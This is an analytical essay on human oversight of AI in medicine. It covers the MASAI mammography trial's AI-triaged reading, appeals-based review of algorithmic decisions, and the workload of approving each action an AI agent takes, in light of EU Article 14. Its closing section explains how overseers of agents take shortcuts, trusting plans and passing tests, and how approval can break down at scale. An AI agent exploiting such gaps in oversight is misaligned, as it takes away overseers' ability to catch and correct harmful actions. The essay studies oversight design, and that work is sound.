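Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores throughout but were told to reveal the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading. If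 the AI put a mammogram's risk in roughly the top 1%, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported these results. The table combines the two sets of results.

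| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported service found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers showed that the rate was not more than 20% higher, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that it fell.

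MASAI is good evidence that a service can read some scans less intensively without missing more cancers. It also challenges the view that good review requires a judgment formed independently of the machine. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted readers to be more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, so they did not simply follow the scores.

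Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found about 4% more cancers in this trial than two radiologists did. MASAI's improvement was much larger, but the two trials used different software, so MASAI's visible scores may not explain the difference.

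MASAI can't show how much the choice of second reader contributed, because the AI group also had the scores, the marks and the instruction on recalls. It also doesn't support removing people from screening, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The workload would rise in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because 7% would need a second reading. A commentary in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that the results carry over to the United States. The trial also used only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced.

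The rule also assigns second readers only to exams that the AI gives the top risk score, so these readers are a poor check on cancers the AI misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to one radiologist, who would also have known that the AI had given them a lower score. A second reader might not have found them either, because some were probably invisible at screening.

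Spot checks would be of limited help. Suppose a programme like MASAI's gave a second reading to a random 2% of the lower-scoring mammograms, or about 1,000. If the 55% figure applied there too, the sample would include only about one woman who later developed an interval cancer. Cancer registries, which the trial used, can cover every woman in the programme, but they record a cancer only after it is diagnosed.

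The same retrospective study found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, and someone at the systemic level has to decide whether the rule still makes sense. Article 14 would allow a rule like MASAI's. The radiologists could depart from the AI's score and refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

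### Review only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose a system modelled on courts of appeal. The AI would decide first, and a person would review the decision only if a patient, relative, doctor or insurer appealed. Cohen and colleagues think this would be especially useful for allocating scarce resources, such as organs for transplant.

Experts would spend their time on the disputed cases, and the people affected could supply facts that the AI lacked. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney may factor in the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might still make an exception for a patient there.

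Cohen and colleagues propose varying the depth of review. If the dispute is over a spot on an X-ray, where the AI may be more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer might correct only clear errors. If the complaint is that the algorithm is unfair, the reviewer could review the whole decision from scratch. Reviewers could also group similar appeals, because a large group might reveal a bias that one case would hardly show. For example, one algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to measure their needs, and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

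People can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. Patients know when they don't get a kidney, but not when the CT tool has wrongly cleared their scan. Even people who know about a refusal may not contest it. If software wrongly refused treatment to 100 patients and ten of them appealed, a perfect reviewer would correct only ten of the mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues worry that mainly well-resourced people would appeal, and suggest free assistants to help the others. They also consider fees and penalties for frivolous appeals, but these would discourage the people the assistants are meant to help. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing appeals with other ways of involving people.

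Appeals could be one way to provide the override that Article 14 requires, but a hospital that relied on appeals alone would probably fall short, because its staff would hear only about errors that patients noticed. The GDPR's near-ban on solely automated decisions based on health data may be the greater obstacle, since it applies even if patients can appeal later. California's law on insurance refusals also rules out an appeals-only system.

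### Too many actions to approve

A single request to an AI agent can lead to dozens of actions. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange scans. The agent looks up records, checks for allergies, books machines, moves other appointments and writes to patients. If it handles 300 patients a day and takes 15 actions for each, a rule that a person must approve every action would require 4,500 approvals a day. At ten seconds each, that is 12.5 hours of work. One person handling them all in an eight-hour shift would have about six seconds for each.

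Mitchell and colleagues explain why the task is harder than it looks from the numbers. To judge one action properly, the overseer has to know the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, while the agent produces new material faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also warn that where people's responses become training data, a careless approval could teach the next version of the agent that the action was acceptable.

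People dislike this kind of checking even on a small scale. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or on areas where they had learned the AI was weak. They also wanted to exchange views with other overseers, which an approval button doesn't allow.

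Someone has to review the agent's actions together, because more time for each approval would not catch every problem. Moving one patient's appointment by a week may be harmless. But if the agent moves 40 appointments in a month and most of them belong to frail patients who can't easily object, the hospital has a serious problem that no single approval would reveal.

A hospital could instead require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo or likely to cause harm, set limits on the rest in advance, and have staff review the logs for patterns. If only 20 of the 4,500 daily actions involved cancelling an urgent scan, staff could spend ten minutes on each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. The hospital would have to predict which actions are dangerous, and it would sometimes be wrong. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents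 interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before use.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points, and organisations to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and maintain their skills. These measures take up time the agent was supposed to save, so a hospital under pressure will be tempted to skip them. Article 14 allows selective approval, and someone with six seconds per action could hardly provide the effective oversight it requires.
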